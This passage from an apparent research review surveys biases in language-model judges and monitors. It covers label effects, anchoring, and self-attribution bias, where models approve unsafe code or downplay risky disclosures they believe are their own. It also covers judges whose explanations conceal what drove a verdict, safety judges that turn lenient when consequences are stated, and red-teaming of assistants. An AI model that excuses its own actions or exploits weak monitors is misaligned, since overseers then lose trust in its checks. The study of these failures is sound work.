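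Labeling a response with the name of a well-known model can strongly influence a judge's choice. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write blog posts for the same ten titles. The three models then chose the best post for each title, with no labels, true labels or either of two sets of false labels.

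Claude chose its own posts 47% of the time without labels, 60% when they were labeled as Claude's, 54% when they were labeled as ChatGPT's and 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without labels, 11% when they were labeled as Gemini's and 51% when they were labeled as Claude's. The labels seem to have worked mainly through the models' reputations, since Gemini chose its own posts more often under Claude's name than under its own.

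Saraf and colleagues report shifts of up to 50 percentage points in votes but at most 12 in ratings of coherence, informativeness and conciseness. Part of the gap arises because a forced choice magnifies small preferences. The false labeling also changed the label on every post at once, so a post could gain votes because a competing post was now labeled Gemini. With only ten titles, a few unusual posts could have a large influence on the results.

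"Human" and "AI" labels usually have a smaller effect, which tends to favor the text labeled as human. The eight judges in *Label Effects* trusted health answers more under a human label. In *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of short stories and 100 pairs of factual explanations, with one text in each pair labeled as human and the other as a language model's. When the labels on the stories were swapped, GPT-4o chose the first story 62% of the time instead of 78%, and Gemini 61% instead of 83%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these shifts give b values of 0.39 and 0.57, between those for people judging literary style and for Mechanical Turk workers.

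For the explanations, the shifts were only 4 and 6 percentage points, and too few verdicts changed to rule out chance. GPT-4o showed a larger shift, 18 points, when the choice was between "a human expert in the field" and an unknown source. Some of that shift could be warranted, since expertise is evidence about facts the judge can't check. It is harder to justify a shift caused by a label that only asserts quality. *Structured but Fragile* (Malacaria and Zhang, 2026) tested such a label in cybersecurity planning tasks, where the quality of each defense could be calculated under a fixed model of the attack. It found that calling a poor defense "optimal" greatly improved how language models rated it.

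### When the effect of a label depends on the text

Label effects can be large for individual texts but largely cancel out in an average. Popov's first experiment used four of Popov's own documents, written without AI, and collected 152 scores from each judge for every combination of document and filename. On average, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored a document 0.10 points lower when the filename named Claude than when it named a rival. But the difference was −0.56 for a book chapter, −0.49 for an article about chess and +0.75 for an answer to an economics exam question.

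The 90 machine-written texts showed the same pattern. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, only about 18% of the variation due to labels was the same for every text, compared with about 63% for each of the other two judges. A developer who tests a label on a few documents could therefore find that it raises scores, lowers them or has no effect.

How the judge receives the filename also seems to matter. The software Popov used removed filenames, so they appeared in the prompt instead. Naming Claude there raised the exam answer's score from 3.56 to 4.25. In a small follow-up in which Claude opened uploaded files, the same name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49.

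Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, found that the effect of source labels depended on the topic. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement, once without a source and once under each of nine source labels, for 192,000 ratings in total. Without a source, average agreement was above 90% for every combination of judge and writer.

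Germani and Spitale report that this consensus breaks down when the judges see a source, which is true only for some topics and sources. Most of the changes were small. Attributing statements to "an LLM" changed average agreement by less than one point for every judge. The label "a person from China" lowered average agreement for all four, by as much as 6.18 points for DeepSeek Reasoner. On international politics, the same label lowered agreement by 24.4 points for DeepSeek Reasoner and 14.2 for Grok 2, but only 2.6 for o3-mini.

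DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence was 85% when the author was labeled "a person" and 0% when the label was "a person from China". The explanation in its output was that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle. Grok 2's agreement with a statement in favor of universal public healthcare similarly fell from 95% to 0% when the label changed to "a person from the USA". The judges seem to have assessed whether the statement was typical of its supposed author. These shifts are unwarranted, because a judge's agreement with a claim shouldn't depend on whether its author's compatriots would make it.

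Telling a judge that it had written a statement usually lowered its agreement slightly, the opposite of what Chae and colleagues found. The task may explain the difference. Agreeing with a political opinion can make a judge appear to hold it, which isn't a concern with a list of story ingredients. The effect of an "own" label can also vary by criterion, even for the same judge and text. When Chae and colleagues repeated their experiment with research proposals, the label raised scores for novelty and excitement but lowered them for feasibility.

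### Why names barely changed the medical rankings

Ansari and colleagues also repeated the rankings for 200 of the medical questions with the true author's name on every answer. Self-preference fell from 1.240 places without names to about 1.15 with them, a reduction of 0.094 (95% confidence interval 0.040 to 0.148). They conclude that hiding names does little to prevent self-preference. Their data support this, since the judges favored their own answers even when they saw no names.

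The names may have affected the rankings more than the small change suggests, because the measure compares each judge with the other seven, who saw the same names. If a famous name lifted an answer by one place in every judge's ranking, including that of the model that wrote it, the difference between that model and the other judges would stay the same. The measure would largely fail to detect the kind of reputation effect that Saraf and colleagues found, where the judges shared a liking for one name and a dislike of another.

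Judges that already rank their own answers first can't rank them any higher. Claude Opus 5 gave its own answers an average rank of 1.04 in the blind rankings. If seeing its name led the other judges to rank its answers higher, its measured self-preference would shrink. Claude Opus 5 is the only judge whose reduction in self-preference remained significant after correction for multiple tests, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

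The wording of the labels could matter too. Chae and colleagues told judges that a selection was their own, whereas a judge that sees "GPT-5.6 Sol" has to recognize the name as its own. Popov's results also suggest that wording matters, since labeling a judge's own texts with its company's name made almost no difference for two of the three judges. The medical answers also probably differed more in quality than Saraf's blog posts, and the same b changes fewer choices when quality gaps are large.

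These explanations could all be correct, and we can't tell from the existing experiments how much each contributes. Adding false names to the medical rankings would help if the researchers reported where each judge placed the same answer under each name, not only the gap between judges.

### Whether judges mention the label

Developers may not be able to detect a label effect by reading a judge's explanations. In *The Silent Judge*, swapping the labels shifted GPT-4o's choices between stories by 16 percentage points, so the labels must have changed its choice in at least 16 of the 100 pairs. None of the explanations mentioned a label. The judge instead cited qualities such as clarity and completeness.

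This is weaker evidence of concealed reasoning than it may seem, because the prompt asked the judge to give its choice before a brief reason. The instructions for factual answers also told it to consider correctness and clarity, which gave it little reason to mention authors. Still, the experiment shows that such explanations are useless for detecting the effect.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with six judges, found that some do mention irrelevant labels in their explanations. Swapping human and AI labels on stories shifted verdicts by 7 to 45 points, and at most 1.5% of explanations mentioned the label. But when labels described the writers of factual answers as educated or uneducated, 58% of Gemma-3-27B's explanations and 76% of Qwen3-235B's mentioned this.

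How often a judge's explanations mentioned a label was only loosely related to how much the label affected its choices. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations of factual answers, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. Claude 3 Haiku's explanations never mentioned the supposed date of a story, but labeling one story as new and the other as from 1950 shifted its choices by 71 points. The only reliable way to tell whether a label affects a verdict is to change the label and see whether the verdict changes.

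Models that reason at length before they answer may give explanations that more often reveal the influence of an author label. DeepSeek Reasoner's explanation of its verdict on Taiwan gave the author's nationality as the reason for the low score. That is one case with a very explicit conflict, so it doesn't show how such models treat a subtler cue, such as a filename.

### Looking for bias inside the judge

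Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, compared judges' *activations*, the numbers a network computes at each of its layers while processing a text. They used the same answers with and without seven kinds of misleading cue, including a source label, the prefix "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:". On a scale from 1 to 10, the GPT-2 label lowered the scores Llama-3.1-8B gave by 0.38 points on average, while the GPT-4 label had almost no effect. Unfavorable cues generally lowered the judges' scores much more than favorable ones raised them.

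To locate the bias, Xu and colleagues took cases in which a cue had changed the score by at least two points. They subtracted the activations without the cue from those with it, and summarized the differences as a single direction, v. They could then change the activations h at one layer while the judge was reading an answer:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α made the judge score a clean answer as if it contained the unfavorable cue, while a negative α returned an answer with the cue to nearly its original score. Moving the activations equally far in a random direction had an effect at most a tenth as large, so the result doesn't come just from disturbing the network.

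Part of this direction may not be specific to any one cue. When the researchers substituted the direction for a different cue, the effect was 2 to 2.5 times weaker than with the matching direction, but 2.8 to 4.5 times stronger than with a random one. The shared part could be a general tendency to give lower scores, especially because the researchers had selected cases where scores changed a lot. The steering tests also covered only three of the unfavorable cues. Xu and colleagues claim only that the direction is sufficient to change scores, and leave open whether judges normally rely on it.

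The activations may be more useful for predicting which answers will lose points because of a cue. On three new sets of questions, a simple predictor based on these directions ranked an answer that lost at least one point as more at risk than an unaffected one 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a language model given only the text. Developers can use this method only with judges whose activations they can access.

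Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to remove self-preference by changing a model's activations. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries of news articles with GPT-3.5's, and three other models voted on which was better. When Llama chose its own summary but most of the other models preferred GPT-3.5's, the researchers counted Llama's vote as unjustified. Adding a suitable vector to Llama's activations reversed up to 97% of these votes, while a written reminder about self-preference reversed none.

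However, the directions calculated by averaging differences in activations also reversed 87% to 93% of the votes in which Llama had rightly preferred its own summary. Those directions mostly made Llama vote for the other model's summary, whether or not it was better. Retraining Llama on examples of justified and unjustified votes corrected only 49% of the unjustified ones but reversed just 11% of the justified ones.

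## Earlier turns, earlier scores and stated consequences in automated judges

Steering a judge internally requires access to its activations, but any developer can change its prompt. In automated systems, the prompt often contains much more than the item to be rated, such as earlier turns of a conversation, a score from the previous round, worked examples or a note on what the ratings are for. Several experiments kept the item the same and varied only this other material.

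### A counterargument as a reply or as a rival answer

Models accept an opposing argument more readily when a user raises it in conversation than when they compare it with their own answer. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, measured this difference in eight models, using multiple-choice questions on logic, medicine, common sense and academic subjects. They chose questions on which another model had given a different answer, so that the tested model was right about half the time.

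Each model then read the other model's full reasoning in one of two formats. In one, the reasoning was the user's next message, with a request to weigh it against the model's earlier analysis. In the other, the model saw both answers together in a new prompt and was asked which was more accurate. The table shows how often each model adopted the other answer.

| Model | As a user's reply | Side by side |
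|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.0% | 56.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% |
| Average | 56.1% | 43.6% |

GPT-4o mini showed the opposite effect, and the differences for DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini could be due to chance. The Llama models account for much of the average.

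Models changed their answers more often in the reply format than in a side-by-side comparison, but they ended up right about as often. They abandoned 45% of correct answers in the reply format, against 31% in the comparison, and 66% of wrong answers, against 56%. If half of the first answers were correct, about 61% of the final answers would be right after a reply and 62% after a side-by-side comparison.

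The user's role may not explain the whole gap, because a reply necessarily puts the other answer last and the two formats also worded the request differently. Wording alone had a larger effect than format. When the user's message gave only the other answer and neutrally asked the model to assess it, models adopted it 24.1% of the time. When the user asserted what the answer should be, models adopted it 84.5% of the time and gave up three-quarters of their correct answers. Neither message included an argument. A model might reasonably take an assertion as a correction from someone who knows the answer, but about half of these assertions were wrong.

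### Challenging a judge after its verdict

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, ran a similar test on verdicts about AI responses. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each compared 100 pairs of responses, for 200 verdicts in total. Asking the same question again changed two verdicts, and neutrally inviting the judge to reconsider changed none. When a follow-up message favored the response the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts changed, and 74% changed when the message cited experts who disagreed.

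These changes mostly made the verdicts worse. Where human preferences were available, 64% of the reversals moved away from them. Of the verdicts on which the two judges initially disagreed, 75% changed, compared with 43% of the others. The judges' stated confidence was not a useful warning sign, because it was always between 70 and 100 out of 100.

In a second version of the test, the message favored a response picked without regard to the judge's verdict, so it supported the verdict about half the time. Only 19.4% of verdicts changed, and the judges ended up choosing the favored response no more often than after a neutral question. Dutta and Moharir conclude that challenges can overturn verdicts without steering the judge toward a particular answer.

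The two versions are hard to reconcile. If messages against the verdict overturned 49% of verdicts, and about half of the messages in the second version opposed the verdict, those messages alone should have changed about 24% of verdicts. The favored response should also have gained. Something else probably differed between the runs, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but in both versions verdicts changed far more often after a challenge than after a repeat. Wu found the same contrast among fifteen judges, most of which rejected a false record of their choice but changed their choice when faced with open disagreement.

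### Sticking to an answer and giving way

A judge can seem both stubborn and easily swayed if it never changes its verdict when asked again but often changes it when challenged. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these two tendencies. In their main tests, Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice from a fictitious second model with a stated accuracy, and chose again. The prompt for the second choice sometimes showed Gemma's first answer and sometimes hid it behind a placeholder. Because a model remembers only what is in its prompt, hiding the answer removes it completely, which experimenters cannot do with a person.

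Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible to it and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden. Without any advice, Gemma never changed a visible answer. When advice contradicted its first answer, it switched 39.2% of the time with the answer visible and 85.0% with it hidden.

To see whether such switching is reasonable, suppose a model has confidence c in its answer and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees. By Bayes' rule, its confidence should become

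c(1 − a) / [c(1 − a) + (1 − c)a]

When an adviser disagrees, a model's first answer becomes more likely wrong than right only if the model's initial confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. A model that is 75% sure should keep its answer when an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, although its confidence should drop to 56%. With its first answer hidden, Gemma switched more often than not until its initial confidence reached 96%. Below 77% confidence, it mostly switched even when the adviser was right only half the time, no better than chance. Contradicting advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it by about the right amount.

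So showing the model its earlier answer makes it more confident in that answer, and disagreement makes it lose too much confidence. This would explain the results of Dutta and Moharir, although answering latitude questions is very different from comparing open-ended responses. Kumaran and colleagues link the first effect to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to see an option more favorably because they chose it.

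### Rating an action in the model's own earlier turn

Coding agents often check their own work before they submit it. A developer can arrange this in three ways:

- **Same turn.** The model writes the code and rates it in a single response.
- **Previous turn.** The code stands in the conversation as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context.** A new conversation begins with the user presenting the code and asking for a rating.

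Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) compared these formats in *Self-Attribution Bias*, using ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. The models rated the correctness of code changes and the risk of various actions. They often rated the same action as safer or more correct when the conversation presented it as their own. Khullar and colleagues call this *self-attribution bias*. Unlike self-preference, it appears in ratings of identical text.

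The clearest results come from code that GPT-5 wrote to fix real software problems, because automated tests showed which fixes worked. Khullar and colleagues measured the chance that GPT-5 would rate a randomly chosen working fix higher than a randomly chosen failing one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-5 scored 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 when the code was in its previous turn, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the code in the same turn.

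The separation fell because ratings of failing code rose more than ratings of working code. Adding the same amount to every rating would have left this measure unchanged. GPT-5 could spot the same faults in a fresh context, so a lack of skill doesn't explain why it missed them.

Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a disclosure of confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and at 0 when the conversation presented the disclosure as the model's own action. Shifts toward a higher risk rating were five to ten times rarer than shifts toward a lower one. In one code-review setting, models were five times as likely to approve an unsafe change when it was presented as their own. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer produced no consistent improvement.

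At least part of the change in ratings in longer conversations is unwarranted, because the ratings of code became less accurate. Some of the change might be justified, since the model has seen why it took the action.

Merely telling a model in a fresh context that it had written the code had little effect. Average risk ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. This result is closer to that of Chae and colleagues than the two papers' conclusions suggest. Their "own" and "other" labels moved scores by 0.43 points on a scale from 1 to 7, which is about 7% of the range, while half a point out of ten is 5%.

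### Why tests on fixed examples overstate reliability

Developers usually test a monitor on a fixed set of examples, often written by other models or people. Khullar and colleagues show how this can hide the problem. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code, it scored 0.99 in both the same-turn and previous-turn formats. A developer who saw only that result would conclude that the format does no harm, but the score would be closer to 0.9 once the monitor was deployed to check its own code.

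This comparison changes the judge as well as the author, so Claude might be less susceptible than GPT-5. Khullar and colleagues address this by having models rate each other's code in many combinations. The bias was largest when a model rated its own code and much smaller, often absent, when it rated another model's. If the prompt had made models more lenient toward all code, ratings would have risen in every combination.

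Tests on fixed examples sometimes reveal the bias. Ratings of computer-use scenarios that no tested model had generated still shifted when the conversation presented the actions as the model's own. Even so, a good score on fixed examples is weak evidence of how a model will rate its own work.

A fresh context also doesn't guarantee a better review. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 items (code, documents and scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, then asked the same model to find them. Reviews in a fresh session had an average F1 of 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for a single review in a session containing the full history, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fresh reviews clearly beat a second review in the original session, which scored 21.7%.

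These results are tentative because scores varied widely between runs and Song excluded one run whose records could not be verified. They also don't contradict Khullar and colleagues' findings. Song inserted the errors afterwards, so the model was looking for mistakes it hadn't made, which is when self-attribution bias is weakest.

### A previous score in the prompt

Many systems have a judge score a draft, send it back for revision if the score is too low, and score it again. The old score can easily remain in the judge's prompt. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the new score, using 20 fixed texts and eight judges. Each judge scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance.

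The judges saw each text in three conditions: with no history, with a note calling it a revision, and with that note plus an attempt number and a previous score. The researchers chose the previous score at random from values below 4, so it carried no information about the text. The table compares the third condition with the first.

| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
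| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The fall in score was statistically significant for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B, though it was tiny for Llama 3.3 70B. Larger or generally more capable judges don't seem to be less susceptible, since the two largest shifts came from Claude and GPT-4.1. On average, scores fell by about 0.3 points for creative writing, factual answers and summaries, but by only 0.05 for code reviews.

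GPT-4.1 gave one creative-writing text 5.00 with no history, 4.80 when the prompt called it a revision and about 4.36 with a previous score, whatever that score was. With ordinary anchoring, a previous score of 1 would have lowered the new score more than a previous score of 3.9. On one of the summaries, GPT-4.1's score did depend on the previous score, rising by 0.27 for each extra point, or about 0.8 points across the range tested.

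The shift may therefore come partly from a pull toward the previous score and partly from what the judge infers from it. Any score below the passing mark implies that the text has already failed once, and the judge can mark it more strictly for that reason. The experiment can't separate these effects, because no previous score was above 4 and the third condition also added the attempt number. If judges anchor on the number, a high previous score should raise their scores.

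This inference would be sensible if the previous score were real. Kapetanovic and colleagues note that earlier scores can help human raters calibrate their own when individual ratings are noisy. The shifts here are errors because the earlier scores were random, but the judges had no way to detect that.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning as remedies

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to the prompt, using GPT-4.1 and the same summary. In one, they told the judge to ignore earlier scores and revision history, and in the other they made it analyze each criterion before scoring. Neither change reduced the drop caused by the previous score. The drop was 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt, 0.46 with the warning and 0.63 with step-by-step analysis.

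The warning stopped the judge's score from following the size of the previous score. It also raised scores from 3.82 to 4.04 when the prompt contained a previous score. Scores without any history rose just as much, so the warning did not narrow the gap between scores with and without history.

The warning worked better on real data. GPT-4.1 sorted 441 marketing messages from a compliance system into three categories. People had already determined the correct category for each message, and an earlier model had misclassified about half of them. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it didn't see the old label, but only 11.3% when the prompt included it.

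The researchers supplied a wrong label for the messages that the earlier model had classified correctly. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the prompt contained the wrong label. With step-by-step analysis, accuracy still fell, from 68.0% to 62.6%.

Every earlier label in this test was wrong, so the results measure only the harm. A correct label would presumably have helped, and a system whose first model is fairly accurate might gain more than it loses. But a second judge that relies on the first no longer provides an independent check, even if its accuracy improves. Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant history out of the prompt.

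### Examples with more acceptances than rejections

Developers also put scores into prompts to show a judge how to use the scale. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) proposes adding one scored example from the same category as the item being judged, so that scores vary less from one item to the next. It compares good examples, bad examples and one of each, because an example that makes scores more consistent may also raise or lower them.

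Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested how the mix of verdicts in such examples affects a judge. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, read answers to questions about videos and decided whether each matched the reference answer. Its prompt included four worked examples, of which one, two or three ended in acceptance. The 200 answers from each of two datasets stayed the same, and two people had labeled them independently, with a language model settling disagreements. These are the acceptance rates:

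| Examples ending in acceptance | NExT-QA | MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 of 4 (two sets) | 55.5%, 55.0% | 61.5%, 66.0% |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human consensus | 56.5% | 63.5% |

With three accepting examples, the judge accepted 29.5 and 19.5 percentage points more answers than people did. Three rejecting examples did not produce a comparable shift toward rejection. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already tended to accept answers, so accepting examples strengthened this tendency while rejecting examples only offset it. They did not record the probabilities needed to test this explanation.

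The claim that the effect goes only one way is based on a single set of examples for each direction. The accepting set also had a different mix of question types, although these types differed too little in accuracy to explain such a large jump. With one example instead of four, accepting examples again raised acceptance rates, by 5 and 7 points on average, but results varied by up to 18 points depending on the example used. It is therefore fairly safe to say that accepting examples can make this judge lenient, but it is less certain that rejecting examples can't make it strict.

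The judge's total number of errors barely changed. On NExT-QA, it disagreed with the human consensus on 73 of 200 answers with the accepting examples and on 63 to 82 with the other sets. But 66 of those 73 errors were wrong acceptances, whereas errors with the other sets were split about evenly between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. The acceptance rates with the other sets looked accurate only because the two kinds of error cancelled out. A developer would have needed to track both accuracy and the acceptance rate to see the effect of the examples and how unreliable the judge was.

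### Stated consequences of the verdict

A prompt may also state what will happen as a result of the judge's ratings. These consequences have no bearing on whether a response is safe, so stating them should not change its rating. Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Context Over Content*, tested whether it does, using 1,520 fixed responses and three judges: Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1 that writes out its reasoning. The responses included harmless answers, refusals, and both subtly and openly harmful answers.

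Each judge labeled every response as safe or unsafe, once with a neutral prompt and once with each of three added statements. Two statements described something bad happening to models with low scores, and the third described something good happening to models with high scores. The added statements generally made the judges more lenient. At the most extreme, the DeepSeek-R1 judge labeled 33.1% of the subtly harmful responses from HarmBench, a safety test set, as unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% with a statement about consequences. Labels for subtly harmful responses tended to shift most, probably because these responses leave the most room for doubt.

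The typical effect was much smaller. Gupta and colleagues report average falls in the unsafe rate of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points for each judge and statement across two safety sets, HarmBench and WildGuard, but their detailed results give smaller averages, from 0.3 to 2.6 points. The fall was about 2.7 points on HarmBench and only half a point on WildGuard. Across both sets, the unsafe rate fell in 46 of 72 comparisons, rose in 16 and stayed the same in 10. On a third set, made up of general questions, judges mostly became stricter, labeling more refusals unsafe.

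It is also unclear whether the judges were reacting to the consequences. Promising a reward for high scores gives a careful judge a reason to be stricter, because an unsafe model would reach more people. Yet it made judges more lenient, much as the threats did. Gupta and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever the stakes seem high. More simply, any extra sentence about a safety program might change the labels slightly. Adding a sentence that mentions no consequences would test this. Repeating the neutral prompt would also have helped, especially for the DeepSeek-R1 judge, whose answers involved some randomness.

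A keyword search of 4,560 reasoning texts from the DeepSeek-R1 judge found no mention of the consequences. Gupta and colleagues conclude that developers can't detect the bias by reading a judge's reasoning. This is plausible, since *The Silent Judge* likewise found no mention of author labels, but a keyword search can miss paraphrases. The count of zero is also surprising, because the search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence" and "production", which should appear occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests. The search may not have covered the full reasoning.

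If the leniency is real, judges can react to context that shouldn't affect their verdicts. Yet the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested barely adapted when the definition of safety changed, which should have affected their verdicts.

### Comparing sizes and looking for human counterparts

These experiments measure different things (changes in scores, acceptance rates and answers), so their raw numbers can't be ranked against each other. Studies that give percentages before and after can be roughly compared by their differences in log-odds, which is the scale used for b in the Bradley–Terry formula.

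| Change in context | Percentages compared | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting instead of balanced examples (Ahmad and colleagues) | 55% and 86%; 64% and 83% accepted | 1.6; 1.0 |
| Argument as a reply instead of side by side (Kim and Khashabi) | 44% and 56% adopted | 0.5 |
| Stated consequences, largest case (Gupta and colleagues) | 33% and 23% labeled unsafe | 0.5 |
| Wrong earlier label (Kapetanovic and colleagues) | 76% and 68% correct | 0.4 |

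The table does not show that examples matter most in general. The examples row comes from one small judge and one unusual set of examples, the consequences row shows the most extreme of many results, and the replies row averages eight models that differed greatly. Acceptance rates also depend on how many items lie near the passing mark. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 7B lowered their scores by similar amounts when shown a previous score, but Qwen's acceptance rate fell twice as much.

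Of these effects, anchoring is the best tested in people. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which Kapetanovic and colleagues recount, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. They estimated 25% after seeing 10 and 45% after seeing 65. In experiments by Schroeder and colleagues, human annotators also moved toward suggested labels, although some of those changes may have been corrections. Some of the automated judges, by contrast, marked a text down by the same amount whatever its previous score.

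Choice-supportive bias in people resembles self-attribution bias. However, Khullar and colleagues didn't ask people to rate their own code in different formats, and people can't forget having written it. The closest human evidence on the balance of examples comes from Toker and colleagues, who found that the first reviews annotators read affected their later scores. Those reviews came without verdicts, so the annotators were reacting to the texts themselves. Kim and Khashabi, and Gupta and colleagues, tested only models, so their work doesn't show whether human raters would yield more to a reply than to a rival answer, or become more lenient after reading what their ratings will be used for.

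## What red-teaming records can and cannot show

Unlike the experiments so far, red-teaming projects don't usually set out to test the effect of context, but they often produce a similar comparison because the person who attacked a model rates the outcome and other people later rate the same transcript. The red-teamer planned the attack, wrote half of the conversation and saw each reply as it arrived, while a reviewer reads only the finished transcript. A difference between their ratings could come from context or from other differences between the raters, because nobody assigned them to their roles at random.

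### One red-teamer and three reviewers

In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) described a red-teaming project at Anthropic. Between November 2021 and June 2022, 324 crowdworkers in the United States made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say something harmful. Before each attempt, the red-teamer briefly described the plan in writing. After each message, the assistant gave two replies, and the red-teamer chose the more harmful one. At the end, the red-teamer rated the attempt from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). By these self-ratings, about 35% of attempts succeeded.

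Ganguli and colleagues then drew a random sample of 1,000 transcripts. Half came from an assistant trained with RLHF and half from one that had only received a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless. Three reviewers rated each transcript on the same scale. Fleiss's kappa for the three reviewers and the red-teamer was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2), and to 0.55 when they also left out the red-teamer.

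Most of that rise came from the simpler scale, not from context. Fleiss's kappa treats a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, so raters who differ only in degree lower it.

Leaving out the red-teamer raises kappa from 0.49 to 0.55, which understates how much the red-teamer's ratings differed from the reviewers'. Four raters form six pairs, three of which include the red-teamer, so 0.49 is roughly the average of the reviewers' kappa with each other (0.55) and their kappa with the red-teamer, which would be about 0.43. If 35% of all ratings were successes, reviewers agreed with each other on about 80% of pairs of ratings and with the red-teamer on about 74%.

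The paper gives no confidence intervals. With 1,000 transcripts, an unlucky sample of conversations probably can't explain the gap, but a few unusual reviewers could.

### What only the red-teamer knew

We would expect this gap if context affected the ratings, because the red-teamer had information that the reviewers probably lacked. The clearest example is the red-teamer's plan. Ganguli and colleagues don't say in their text whether reviewers saw the red-teamer's description of it, but the public dataset stores that description separately from the transcript, which weakly suggests that the reviewers didn't see it.

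A red-teamer's plan can change what they count as success. Suppose a red-teamer tries to make the assistant insult a politician, but it makes an unkind joke about voters instead. The red-teamer may record a failure because the plan didn't work, while a reviewer who doesn't know the plan may record a success because the assistant said something bad. In CASE-Bench, people's safety labels depend on the stated situation, and a stated intention may have a similar effect.

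The red-teamer also saw two replies at every turn. A mildly offensive reply can look worse beside a polite alternative, and a reviewer who reads only the chosen reply misses that contrast.

The effort an attempt takes may also affect how a red-teamer rates the result. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups made 82 attempts to get harmful output from a model. An attempt took 6.7 turns on average and 26 at most, and participants scored effort highest of the six kinds of workload in a standard questionnaire. After 26 turns, someone might count a slightly harmful response as a success, or might think it wasn't worth the effort.

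Kappa falls whether red-teamers claim too many successes or too few, so it can't show which they did. In a pilot evaluation by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, red-teamers reported how many of their attacks had worked, and separate annotators labeled whether the application had broken its rules. On a ten-point risk scale, three applications scored 2.0, 3.1 and 1.9 based on the red-teamers' reports, and 3.9, 5.4 and 4.2 based on the annotators' labels. The red-teamers may have underreported their successes, but they counted attacks while the annotators labeled conversations, so the scores don't measure quite the same thing.

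### Other differences between the raters

Red-teamers and reviewers were also recruited and paid differently. Of the 324 red-teamers, 307 worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk and earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so finishing quickly paid better. Ganguli and colleagues noticed that some of them repeated one formula with small variations. The reviewers all came from the freelancing platform Upwork and earned at least $20 an hour, so they had no reason to hurry.

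The reviewers also shared a chat channel with each other and the researchers, where they could ask questions and discuss examples, and this may have led them to a common standard. They had plenty of practice too. The researchers' survey of reviewers' well-being drew on a pool of 15 people, and if those 15 produced all 3,000 ratings, each rated about 200 transcripts on average. Either the discussion or the practice could make reviewers agree with each other more than with an outsider, even if everyone had the same information about each attack.

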